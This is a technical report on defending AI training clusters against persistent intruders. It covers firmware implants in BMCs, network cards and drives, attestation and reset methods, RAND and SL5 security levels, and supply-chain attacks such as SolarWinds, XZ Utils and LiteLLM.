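A network card handles everything a host sends and receives, and can usually read and write the host's memory directly. The IOMMU, a part of the processor, can restrict each device to certain areas of memory. Operators of training clusters often relax these restrictions so that network cards can pass data straight to the accelerators. An implant in a card's firmware could then copy or alter model weights in transit, or change the operating system's memory after a rebuild.

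In 2010, Loïc Duflot, Yves-Alexis Perez and colleagues at the French government's cybersecurity agency demonstrated that they could take over a Broadcom network card from across the network, through a flaw in its remote-management feature, and use it to reach the host's memory. There appears to be no public report of anyone finding an implant in a network card in a real attack.

A compromised card might also attack the BMC. In a modern server, the BMC reads information about the network cards, power supplies and GPU boards from the components themselves, over an internal connection. Moore points out that nothing on this connection verifies what a component is, and found mistakes in how BMC software processes the information. An intruder could exploit these mistakes with a counterfeit part or a genuine card with altered firmware. Replacing the BMC's firmware would then be only a temporary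 fix, because the card could attack the BMC again.

Data processing units (DPUs) are network cards with their own processors, memory and operating system. Cloud companies use them to control a server's networking and storage out of reach of the customer's software. The operator has to reinstall a DPU separately from its host. Moore's results cover NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a DPU common in AI clusters. Moore also found several flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC program, and names NVIDIA among the companies that use it. NVIDIA's researchers had presented 18 BMC bugs in 2023.

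Accelerators hold the model weights and the data being processed, so an implant in one could read both and make small changes to the results of calculations. Modern accelerators generally check a signature before they accept new firmware, which makes an implant difficult to install. No one seems to have publicly reported an implant in an accelerator or a DPU, but few people outside the manufacturers have the tools to look for one. GPU servers are also exposed through their BMCs. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* notes that shared management networks can connect thousands of servers in a GPU cloud, so one compromised BMC could let an intruder reach other infrastructure.

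The evidence for drives is stronger. In 2013, Jonas Zaddach and colleagues altered the firmware of an ordinary hard drive to replace chosen data as the host wrote it, slowing the drive by less than 1%. In 2015, Kaspersky reported that a group it called Equation had tools for rewriting the firmware of drives from several large manufacturers, though Kaspersky found very few victims of these tools.

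A drive implant could interfere with the rebuild itself. Altered firmware could report that the drive's built-in erase function had succeeded without erasing anything. It could also store the known-good image correctly, pass the operator's check, and then supply an altered file the next time the server starts. dm-verity would detect this for the files it covers, unless the drive had also altered the programs that load before the check begins.

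### Firewalls

Firewalls and similar appliances also have boot software, and intruders have attacked it recently. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER*, published in 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an implant on Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. RayInitiator alters the firewall's boot loader. Each time the firewall starts, RayInitiator prepares the device for LINE VIPER, a second program that runs in memory and loads whatever tools the intruders want.

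The RayInitiator implant survives restarts and firmware upgrades, according to Security Affairs' *UK NCSC warns that attackers exploited Cisco firewall zero-days to deploy RayInitiator*. An administrator could therefore install Cisco's latest software and still have the intruder on the device.

NCSC found it only on models without secure boot. Cisco had already stopped supporting some of these models and was due to stop supporting the rest by 30 September 2025. The intruders had apparently improved their methods. NCSC's *Line Dancer* describes a program used in attacks on the same family of firewalls in late 2023 and early 2024. The program ran only in memory, and NCSC asked owners to contact Cisco before restarting an affected device, probably because a restart would have destroyed the evidence.

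An AI company may have thousands of new servers with strong firmware protection behind an old firewall that has none. The firewall is the easier target, and an intruder there can see which machines communicate and try to reach them again after each rebuild. Replacing the firewall would probably reduce the risk more than checking the firmware of every network card. The BRICKSTORM cases showed that intruders often don't need to alter an appliance's boot software to stay on it.

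### How likely such an implant is

Firmware implants are much rarer than scheduled tasks, stolen passwords and altered programs. Only four families of boot-firmware implant were publicly known by the end of 2022. For the two best known, Kaspersky and ESET each confirmed just one infected machine. Moore lists only one resident BMC implant, iLOBleed, in a history of the subject covering more than a decade.

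Firmware implants are less common than ordinary footholds partly because they take more effort. The intruder has to write code for a particular hardware model, and a mistake can stop the server from starting and draw attention. An ordinary foothold takes minutes to install and works on almost any server with the same operating system. If the operator removes it, the intruder can often get back in with a stolen password.

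But few cases are known partly because people seldom look for them. Ordinary security software runs on the operating system and can't inspect a BMC. ESET confirmed LoJax with a new tool for scanning boot firmware, and Kaspersky found MoonBounce with a similar tool that it had included in its products only since 2019. iLOBleed had been in use for at least a year before it was discovered, and might have gone unnoticed for longer if the intruders had not started wiping disks. An implant that only copied files once a month, on a model that no scanner supports, could easily still be unknown.

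Frequent rebuilding increases these rare implants' share of the time intruders have access. Suppose one intruder in 50 leaves a firmware implant and the other 49 leave ordinary footholds. Without rebuilds, an ordinary foothold might last 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage. If the firmware implant lasts 393 days, the average for the BRICKSTORM intruders, it accounts for about 6% of the intruders' total days of access. With weekly rebuilds, an ordinary foothold lasts 3.5 days on average, and the firmware implant's share rises to 70%. Even if only one intruder in 1,000 used a firmware implant, its share would still be about 10%.

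These figures assume that intruders with ordinary footholds don't come back. If they can return through a stolen credential or an overlooked machine, they have little reason to bother with firmware, and the operator should close those routes first. Once the operator has done so, firmware is one of the few ways left for an intruder to stay. Government-backed intruders are the most likely to try it, and the weights of a leading AI model are valuable enough to interest several governments.

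Old network appliances and BMCs are the most likely targets, because intruders have attacked both in recent years and can often reach them over a network. Boot firmware is harder to change on a modern server that checks it in hardware. Implants in network cards, accelerators and drives would take the most specialised work, so an operator with limited time should leave those components until last.

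## Resetting firmware and proving that it is clean

An administrator who suspects an implant in a BMC will usually install the latest firmware and then check the version number. But the BMC's existing firmware receives the new file, writes it to the chip and reports the result, so an implant there can discard the file and still report the new version, as iLOBleed did. Most network cards and drives also install their own updates. The administrator therefore needs a way to write firmware that bypasses the code already on the component, or evidence that this code can't forge showing what the component is running.

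### What each reset method relies on

Many administrators update firmware with a tool that runs on the server's operating system. The tool sends the file to the component, which installs it. Rebuilding the host first removes most doubts about the operating system and the tool, but the component's old firmware still installs the update.

An update through the BMC bypasses the host's operating system. Binarly (2023), a company that sells firmware security tools, notes that a BMC can rewrite a server's boot firmware even while the operating system is shut down. This is a good way to reset boot firmware if the BMC is clean, but an intruder who controls the BMC chooses what gets written, so the operator should deal with the BMC first.

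A technician can also disconnect the server's power and write the memory chip directly with a separate device. None of the server's code runs, so an implant can't interfere. The technician can save the old contents as evidence, write the new firmware and read it back to check it. The operator then has to trust only the writing device and the source of the firmware file. But the work is slow. If opening a server, writing the BMC and boot-firmware chips and testing the machine takes 45 minutes, a cluster of 2,048 hosts would need 1,536 hours, or about 38 weeks for one technician. The chips may also hold serial numbers and settings that the technician has to restore without restoring anything an intruder hid among them. On accelerators and network cards, the memory is often hard to reach.

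Some servers keep a protected copy of their firmware that the running system can't change, and a separate security chip can restore the firmware from that copy without a technician's visit. The copy may be old, however. If it has the flaw the intruder used, the operator has to update it before reconnecting the server to the management network.

Replacing the part works when nothing else does, but the operator must then trust the manufacturer and everyone who handled the new part. A compromised network card could attack a new BMC board, so the operator should reset or replace every suspect part before switching the server back on.

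| Method | What the operator relies on | Could an implant in the component interfere? |
|---|---|---|
| Update through the operating system | The operating system, the tool and the component's old firmware | Yes |
| Update through the BMC | The BMC and usually the component's old firmware | Yes, if the component installs the update itself |
| Direct writing to the chip | The writing device and the firmware file | No |
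| Restoring a protected copy | The security chip and the stored copy | No, if the protection works |
| Replacing the part | The manufacturer and the delivery chain | No, but other parts of the server might |

### Protect, detect and recover

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published as SP 800-193, is NIST's guidance on this problem for manufacturers, administrators and buyers. Earlier NIST guidance dealt with boot firmware, but SP 800-193 covers all the firmware in a machine and the data it depends on. It groups defences into protection, detection and recovery.

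Protection means that a component accepts new firmware only with a valid signature, and that nothing can write to the chip by another route. Detection means checking the firmware for changes, normally before it runs. Recovery means restoring a good version when a check fails. According to *Signed Recovery*, BIOS Guard helps protect the boot firmware on Intel machines, and Boot Guard helps detect changes to it.

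A server needs protection, detection and recovery because each one can fail. If it has only protection, one mistake in the signature check lets an intruder install an implant undetected. If it can detect changes to its firmware but can't recover from them, it won't start after a change. That stops the implant from running, but an intruder who can write to the firmware of a whole cluster could disable every server by corrupting that firmware.

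The settings need protection as well as the code, because an intruder can hide a program in some BMCs' settings backups, as Moore found.

A manufacturer's statement that a server follows SP 800-193 may apply to only some of the server's parts. Myerson explains in *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* that a drive can have its own controller and firmware, and may need its own root of trust for recovery. Some manufacturers don't supply firmware updates, and NIST notes that a device may receive few or none in its lifetime. Buyers should therefore request a list showing, for each component, who can write its firmware, what checks it and how to restore it.

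### How a root of trust checks a server

Google designed a security chip called Titan for its own servers and described it publicly in 2017. Titan sits between the server's boot-firmware memory and the component that reads it first, such as the BMC, so it can inspect everything that passes between them and block access.

When the server powers up, Titan starts before the main processor. Its first instructions are in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. They use a stored public key to check the signature on Titan's own firmware, which then checks the server's boot firmware. During these checks, Titan holds the rest of the machine in reset, so its processors can't run any instructions. Titan releases them only if the boot firmware passes, so an altered version can't run and conceal the changes.

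After that, each piece of software can check the next, as in the secure boot process described earlier. Some manufacturers put the root of trust in the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) rather than in a separate chip. *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* notes that microcode can protect only a limited part of the machine, which is why many customers add a chip.

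A successful check lets the server start, but a separate server, called the verifier, must also confirm that the check took place. The root of trust records a hash of each piece of firmware and signs the hashes with a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved values. It also sends a new random number each time, which the chip includes in the signed report, so an intruder can't reuse a report from before the break-in.

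Caliptra uses a method that makes false reports harder still. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as an open design that manufacturers can build into processors, accelerators and network chips. Each chip has its own secret, $s$. Unchangeable code in the chip combines the secret with the hash of the firmware, $H(f)$, to produce a signing key:

$$k=F\big(s,\ H(f)\big).$$

Here $F$ is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from $k$ to $s$. The unchangeable code makes $s$ inaccessible before the firmware starts. If an intruder alters the firmware even slightly, $H(f)$ changes and the chip produces a different key. The altered firmware can still send a report but can't sign it with the approved version's key. Titan's keys also depend on the firmware it is running, so Google can fix a flaw in Titan and then issue new certificates that only the corrected chips can use.

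Because Caliptra's design is public, outside researchers can look for mistakes in it. But they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the design, so the operator still has to trust the factory.

The verifier also has to check which chip produced the report. A compromised server could forward the random number to a healthy server and return that server's genuine report. Operators can prevent this by recording each chip's identity when they install the server and accepting a report only from the chip recorded for that server.

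Updates complicate the list of approved values. Suppose a cluster is halfway through an update, and each of the 21 firmware entries in a DGX B300 may be the old version or the new one. If the server combined all the hashes into a single value, there would be $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, legitimate values. Checking each entry separately needs only 42 approved values and also shows which component is wrong.

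Even when attestation works correctly, genuine firmware with a known flaw passes until the operator removes that version from the approved list. The hashes also cover only what the component loaded at start-up, so they don't reveal an intruder who later broke into the running BMC and stayed in its memory. Restarting the BMC during each rebuild removes such an intruder from memory and produces new measurements.

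### Network cards and accelerators

Firmware protection in GPU servers has improved over the past few years, but it is uneven across components. NVIDIA's recent accelerators check signatures on their firmware and can produce signed reports that a verifier compares with values NVIDIA publishes. Its recent network cards have similar functions. For power supplies and other small parts, an operator may have only the version number that the part itself reports.

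*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA accelerators. The features that keep the host out of the accelerator's memory and verify the accelerator's code depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. The paper argues that the accelerator should control these features itself, so that they still work when an intruder controls the host. It also notes that manufacturers' security claims for such products exclude physical attacks.

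In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research institute RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap" in hardware auditing. The gap has probably narrowed for signature checks and attestation. It has narrowed less for auditing, because a signature shows that the manufacturer approved the firmware, but not that anyone outside the company has examined the code.

Operators can keep a list of which components supply signed measurements and which report only a version number. If an intruder has controlled a host for some time, replacing a card that reports only a version number is a higher priority than replacing one that has just passed attestation.

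### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

Signature checks are only as reliable as the code that performs them. Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, needed three attempts over about a year to fix one mistake in its BMCs.

A Supermicro BMC checks the signature on a firmware image before installing it. NVIDIA's security researchers found that the image determined which of its parts the BMC checked. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could therefore install altered firmware that still passed the check. The firmware would survive restarts and could give an intruder lasting control of the BMC and the server.

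Supermicro released a fix in January 2025, but researchers at Binarly bypassed it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro models (Ivanov, 2025, *Broken Trust*). The company disclosed both problems in September and released more fixes. Binarly bypassed those too (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). One of the September fixes had removed checks that the January fix added. Supermicro released a third set of fixes in January 2026, and Binarly confirmed that these work.

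The flaw in the other models also defeated their root of trust. When the BMC started, the root of trust checked only the boot loader, not the BMC's kernel. An altered kernel that got past the installation check would run at every start, even with the root of trust switched on and working as designed.

When Binarly found earlier that some Supermicro products used test keys to check firmware, Supermicro replied that this root of trust made the discovery harmless. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told The Hacker News (2025) that the new flaw showed this was inaccurate. Binarly benefits from the publicity because it sells a product that detects such flaws, but it also gave Supermicro working demonstrations, and Supermicro confirmed the flaws.

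Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* rates the severity of the last round of flaws at 7.2 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs high privileges on the BMC, but many BMCs still have factory passwords, and on some servers an intruder on the host can create a BMC account. *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the September flaws.

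Ivanov is still concerned that Supermicro signs firmware with the same private keys, so the old, vulnerable versions still have valid signatures. The new firmware blocks those versions by other means, and Binarly tried to install them and failed. But if someone finds a way round that block, signature checks won't prevent the old versions from being installed. New keys would provide a separate defence.

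The other concern is that Supermicro put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder who already has full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them. Before the fix, the BMC on one of the two motherboards that Binarly studied checked images in a protected environment, separate from that system. The fix should still stop someone who has only an administrator's login.

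Even an operator who promptly installed every update would have been vulnerable for most of 2025. If an untrusted person had administrator access to a BMC during that period, writing firmware directly to its chip is safer than installing the January 2026 fix through the BMC itself.

### When to check and when to rewrite

Separating the management network should come first, because it makes every BMC harder to reach and requires no change to firmware. Each BMC needs a dedicated network port and should accept connections only from a few well-protected administrative machines. The network should also stop BMCs from connecting to one another.

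The operator should then block firmware writes from the host, so that an intruder on the host can't move into the firmware before a rebuild. Depending on the server, the operator can lock the firmware memory, restrict the internal channel to the BMC or turn off updates from the host. Some legitimate work will need an exception. For example, NVIDIA's installer updates ConnectX network cards during a DGX rebuild, so the operator might allow those writes only after the server has started from the clean installer.

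Firmware needs rewriting when a server changes hands, since the previous user may have controlled it completely. Cloudborne showed that deleting a customer's BMC account isn't enough. Firmware also needs rewriting on second-hand servers, machines returned from repair and spare parts of uncertain origin. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends tracking who has handled retired hardware and destroying it securely, to keep stored data and keys from anyone who might later obtain it.

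A suspected break-in is another reason to rewrite firmware, particularly if the intruder had administrator access to the host or the BMC. The operator should save a copy of the old firmware first. Many BMCs keep a backup image that takes over if the main one fails. The operator has to rewrite both images, or an implant in the backup could return the next time the BMC switches to it.

For routine rebuilds, checking firmware through attestation is more practical than rewriting it. Reading and checking the signed measurements usually takes seconds, while the full firmware update for a DGX B300 takes about 46 minutes at best. If an operator rebuilds each of 2,048 hosts every 14 days and an ordinary rebuild takes two hours, adding the firmware update would raise the average number of hosts out of service from 12 to 17.

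Frequent rewriting also breaks some machines, because a power cut or a faulty file can leave a component unable to start. If one write in 10,000 failed, rewriting all 21 entries on 2,048 hosts would disable about four components per cycle. Some could recover from a protected copy, but others would need a technician or a new part. Operators should try each new version on a few hosts first and avoid updating both copies of a BMC's firmware at once.

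Wear from repeated rewriting is a smaller problem. Manufacturers commonly rate the memory chips that hold boot firmware for about 100,000 erasures. Weekly rewriting uses about 260 erasures in five years, and daily rewriting about 1,800. Some BMCs store their firmware in memory rated for only a few thousand erasures, so daily rewriting could use up much of its life. Even on these BMCs, a failed write is likely to cause trouble before wear does.

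The attestation check should happen before the rebuilt server receives its new credentials. In the arrangement described earlier, the provisioning system would issue the single-use token only after the verifier approved the server's measurements. A server with altered firmware would then stay off the main network and receive no new keys that an intruder could steal.

A firmware check can fail without an intruder if a technician replaced a card without recording it or the approved list lacks a new version. If neither explains the failure, the operator can save a copy of the firmware, write a known-good image directly to the chip and repeat the check. If the check fails again, the operator can replace the part.

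### What RAND and the SL5 Standard recommend

RAND's report sets out five security levels for companies that hold valuable model weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and is meant to stop a more capable attacker. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, not a standard that companies must meet.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures for firmware and hardware |
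|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Recent devices with a root of trust |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Security updates on production systems within 21 days, including firmware |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Critical updates within 7 days; suppliers reviewed for security; frequent comparison with a "gold image" |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state groups | Source-code audits of all hardware; automatic verification of devices before they join the network |
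| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made internally or by continuously vetted suppliers; formal verification of key parts; frequent physical inspections |

The deadlines are demanding but feasible. To update 2,048 hosts within seven days, the operator must update about 293 a day. If each host is out of service for 46 minutes, nine or ten will be out at a time.

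RAND's levels don't include scheduled rebuilds. The closest measure is the gold-image comparison at level 3, in which a company keeps a read-only copy of all software relevant to the security of the weights and frequently compares running copies with it. This can detect many of the footholds that a rebuild would remove, but it doesn't remove them. RAND's level 3 also refers to CMMC Level 3's requirements, which leave out periodic refreshing.

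Experts RAND consulted largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, is trying to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029. In the group's preliminary standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

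Most of its firmware requirements concern accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. Each must have an identity key built in during manufacture and accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an intruder fully controls the host. Each must also measure its own start-up and prove the result to a remote verifier. Accelerators must authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on their hosts. The company has to check attestation continuously and keep logs that reveal tampering.

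A buyer can't add most of these features to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to tell manufacturers what they need while the chip is still being designed, and to write those requirements into purchase contracts. The standard's open questions include whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample to confirm that the accelerators reject unsigned firmware, keep the host out of protected memory and produce valid reports. Sampling is good at finding a fault that affects every unit, but much worse at finding a few altered units. If 10 accelerators in a delivery of 16,384 had been tampered with, testing 100 at random would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them. The standard also calls for physically inspecting critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such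 as X-rays and electrical tests.

For boot checks on other components, the standard defers to existing US government rules for national security systems. It sets no schedule for rebuilding servers and doesn't include SI-14, NIST's non-persistence control. This may be because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, while a company can start scheduled rebuilds much sooner. Later versions will cover more controls. A company could carry out every measure in the first version and still leave a server's operating system in place for years.

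## When the image or the system that installs it is compromised

A foothold hidden in the known-good image returns with every rebuild, and comparing hosts with the image doesn't reveal it. In that case, rebuilding more often helps the intruder because it spreads the altered image to more hosts before anyone notices.

### How fast a bad image spreads

In a rolling rebuild that takes $T$ days, a new image reaches a fraction $t/T$ of the hosts after $t$ days. A bad image therefore reaches half the fleet in 7 days on a 14-day cycle and in 12 hours on a daily cycle.

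A short cycle also removes the bad image faster once the operator has a corrected one. Suppose the provisioning system installs the bad image for $D$ days before switching to the corrected one. On average, a host waits $T/2$ days to receive the bad image and then $T/2$ days to receive the corrected one. These delays cancel, so the average host carries the bad image for $D$ days regardless of the cycle length $T$. If $D$ is 2 days and the fleet has 2,048 hosts, a daily cycle puts the bad image on every host for 2 days, while a 14-day cycle puts it on about 293 hosts for 14 days each. Both total about 4,100 host-days of compromise.

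The slower cycle is still much better for an operator who reacts quickly. The operator can rebuild the affected hosts immediately after discovering the problem, and the slower cycle leaves 293 of them to rebuild instead of 2,048. It also leaves fewer stolen credentials to replace.

Operators can rebuild hosts often and still introduce new images slowly, because a rebuild can reuse an older image. For example, they can rebuild every host daily but phase in each new image over two weeks. An ordinary foothold then lasts a day at most, while a bad image still needs 7 days to reach half the fleet. The provisioning system has to keep both images during the changeover and record which one each host received.

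### From source code to the server

Most of the software in an image comes from outside the company that runs it. The operator typically starts with a Linux distribution, which contains thousands of packages, and adds drivers, Python libraries and the company's own programs. An intruder can tamper with the software at any stage between the original source code and the host's disk.

| Stage | What happens there | What an intruder gains |
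|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Developers store and review their code | A backdoor that every later stage treats as genuine |
| Source package | A maintainer bundles a release for others to build | Code that people reading the repository never see |
| Finished packages | Operators download ready-made programs and libraries | Access to everyone who installs the package, often within hours |
| Compiler | Translates source code into programs | Control over any program it translates, while the source stays clean |
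| Build server | Runs the compiler and assembles the image | A chance to change the image just before signing |
| Signing key | Marks the image as approved | The ability to approve images made elsewhere |
| Registry | Stores finished images | The ability to supply an old signed image with a known flaw |
| Provisioning system | Writes images to hosts | A say in what every host runs, and the power to wipe them all |

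An intruder who tampers early in this sequence can reach thousands of organisations but has little control over which ones install the result. Tampering with the last few stages gives the intruder control over a single company's machines.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes the network-monitoring program Orion. According to SolarWinds, intruders had been inside its systems for at least nine months by October 2019, when they tested whether they could add code to an Orion build. The company could not establish how they got in. On 20 February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor called SUNBURST. Ramakrishna (2021), who had become the company's chief executive that January, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that three Orion versions released between March and June 2020 were affected.

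CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program that the intruders put on SolarWinds' build server. The program, also called SUNSPOT, checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. When it was, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish and then put the original back. The intruders never changed the source repository, so a developer who looked at the source before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

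A failed build would have made developers investigate, so the intruders took care to avoid one. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if its hash matched the version they had prepared for, and they wrote the backdoor to produce no compiler warnings.

SolarWinds then signed the finished product as usual. The signature was valid, but customers who checked it learned only that the file came from SolarWinds. Ramakrishna told the senators that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

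Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. The backdoor was useless on a server that could not reach the internet, which is another reason to limit outgoing traffic. SolarWinds found that the intruders had removed their code from the build environment in June 2020, but the attack did not become public until December.

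SUNSPOT survived restarts through a scheduled task, one of the ordinary footholds described at the start. Rebuilding the build server from a clean image would have removed it, but the intruders had stolen credentials and could probably have reinstalled it. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results.

### XZ Utils

Most Linux distributions include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the preparations for the attack on XZ Utils to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute to the project. Over the next two years, Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer who could publish releases. Version 5.6.0, from late February 2024, and version 5.6.1, from 9 March, contained malicious code, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). The code interfered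 with SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the release tarball, the source package that distributions download and build, so someone could have read the whole repository without finding that line. The build process added the backdoor to the finished program only when building packages for certain Linux distributions, so many test builds would have been clean.

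Software developer Andres Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating slow logins on test machines. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured about 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the affected version and 0.3 seconds without it. Distributions had mostly included the affected versions only in pre-release editions. The discovery depended heavily on luck, since a more efficient backdoor might have reached the stable editions that servers use.

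Signatures gave no protection here either. Liguori (2024) pointed out the same day that the culprit clearly had access to the project's signing key.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the Python package that TeamPCP compromised in March 2026, was attacked again in October. The March attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). The company behind LiteLLM responded by moving its releases to a new build pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks.

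Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the October attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an unidentified intruder used the key to obtain an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

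Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the intruder used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Neely (2026) adds in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that the intruder pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version.

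That version was available for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, although one organisation can account for many of them. The malware stole credentials. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it ran whenever Python started, so a training program that never used LiteLLM would have set it off. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the intruder was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

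An operator who built a new image once a day, at a random time, with the newest version of each package would have had about an 8% chance of picking up the malware. Hosts rebuilt from an infected image would have kept running it long after the public library withdrew it. Operators can avoid this by pinning packages, which means listing the exact version and hash of each one. Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because its developers had pinned its packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

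### Holding new images back

An operator can also wait before installing new software, in the hope that somebody else finds the problem first. The necessary wait varies widely.

| Tampered software | Time from release to discovery |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 2 hours |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks |
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | About 9 months |

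The shorter March figure comes from LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* and the longer one from Trend Micro. A one-day delay would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. If an operator with a 14-day cycle had held XZ Utils back for four weeks, the backdoor would still have reached half the fleet. No practical delay would have stopped the SolarWinds attack.

Delay is risky when the new image fixes a flaw. Attackers exploited the vCenter flaw, described earlier, five days after its disclosure. With a 7-day hold and a 14-day rolling rebuild, the average host would receive a fix after 14 days and the last host after 21. The hold alone would use up all the time RAND's level 3 allows for critical updates.

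Ordinary updates can wait two weeks or more, but a security fix is best tried on a few hosts for perhaps a day before going to the whole fleet. Distributions such as Debian usually add security fixes to the version that users already have, so a reviewer has only a small change to read. The review is necessary because an intruder can present tampering as a repair. Version 5.6.1 of XZ Utils included changes to hide errors that the backdoor had caused, and the person responsible discussed them openly as fixes.

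Trial hosts should do real work during the trial and have closely monitored internet access. SUNBURST stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then tried to contact the intruders. A one-week trial would probably have missed it, as would a longer trial on a host whose connections nobody recorded.

### Signatures and provenance records

SolarWinds, XZ Utils and LiteLLM all released tampered software with valid signatures. A signature protects the image only after signing, so it stops an intruder who controls only the registry or the network. Storing the signing key in a hardware device prevents an intruder from copying it, but someone who controls the build server may still be able to send the device a bad image to sign. Mistakes in the code that checks signatures can also defeat them, as in Supermicro's firmware.

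A provenance record identifies the source code, build system and instructions that produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that Google proposed in 2021 and an industry group now maintains, sets three levels for builds. At Level 1 the record exists, but anyone could forge it. At Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At Level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the instructions that each project supplies.

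A truthful record could have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM by naming the lookalike repository, but only to users whose software compared that name with the official one. It could also have shown that the XZ Utils tarball did not come straight from the repository. Jia Tan could have avoided that by putting the missing line in the repository, but someone would have been more likely to read it there.

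SUNSPOT would have been harder to catch because the intruders changed the source only while the compiler was running, so the build record would still have listed the right repository, version and build server. Level 3 isolation makes it harder to plant this kind of malware from another build, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the build service, since the service writes the records.

### Comparing independent builds

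If several people build the same source on separate systems and get identical files, an intruder would have to alter every system in the same way to go unnoticed. A build is called reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the files bit for bit, according to the definition quoted in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). Many builds fall short for harmless reasons, mostly because the compiler records the time or the name of its working folder.

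Debian, one of the most widely used Linux distributions, has made most of its packages reproducible. In its first mass test, in September 2013, 24% of packages were reproducible, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). In May 2026 Levsen reported 97.2% for the next release, called forky, and 95.6% for the current one, trixie, on ordinary Intel and AMD processors. Levsen's figures come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes and comparing the results. A separate stress test by Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work, varies the conditions and gives 95.4% for forky.

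The figure for trixie's security updates was only 82.7%. It covers few packages, and 15 source packages accounted for the failures, but security updates are the packages operators most want to install quickly.

Since May 2026 Debian has blocked new packages from its next release if they can't be reproduced, as well as existing ones that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers later explained that package maintainers can request exceptions. Operators can enforce a similar rule on their own machines with a tool, described in Reproducible Builds (2026), that has two independent builders confirm each package before Debian installs it. In Levsen's example, 60 of a system's 2,268 packages were not reproducible. An operator building an image from those packages would have to remove the 60, examine them or make exceptions for them.

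The Python packages in an AI image are much harder to check. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study in which Jens Dietrich and colleagues tested two automatic rebuilding tools on 12,180 popular releases. The rebuilds were identical to the published files in 15.4% of cases for one tool and 19.1% for the other. When a program ignored harmless differences, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source were acceptable matches. That still leaves too many mismatches to treat each one as a sign of tampering.

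Comparing builds would very likely have exposed SUNSPOT, because a build server without it would have produced a different build of Orion. The comparison would have missed the XZ Utils backdoor, since every builder would have started from the same altered tarball. Giraud reported on Debian's news page that Lucas Nussbaum had launched debaudit, a service that also checks the source packages.

### A compiler that hides its own tampering

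Independent builders may also share a compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He had changed a compiler so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. The altered compiler also recognised its own source code, and added both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read that source would find it clean, but compiling it with the altered compiler would produce another compromised compiler.

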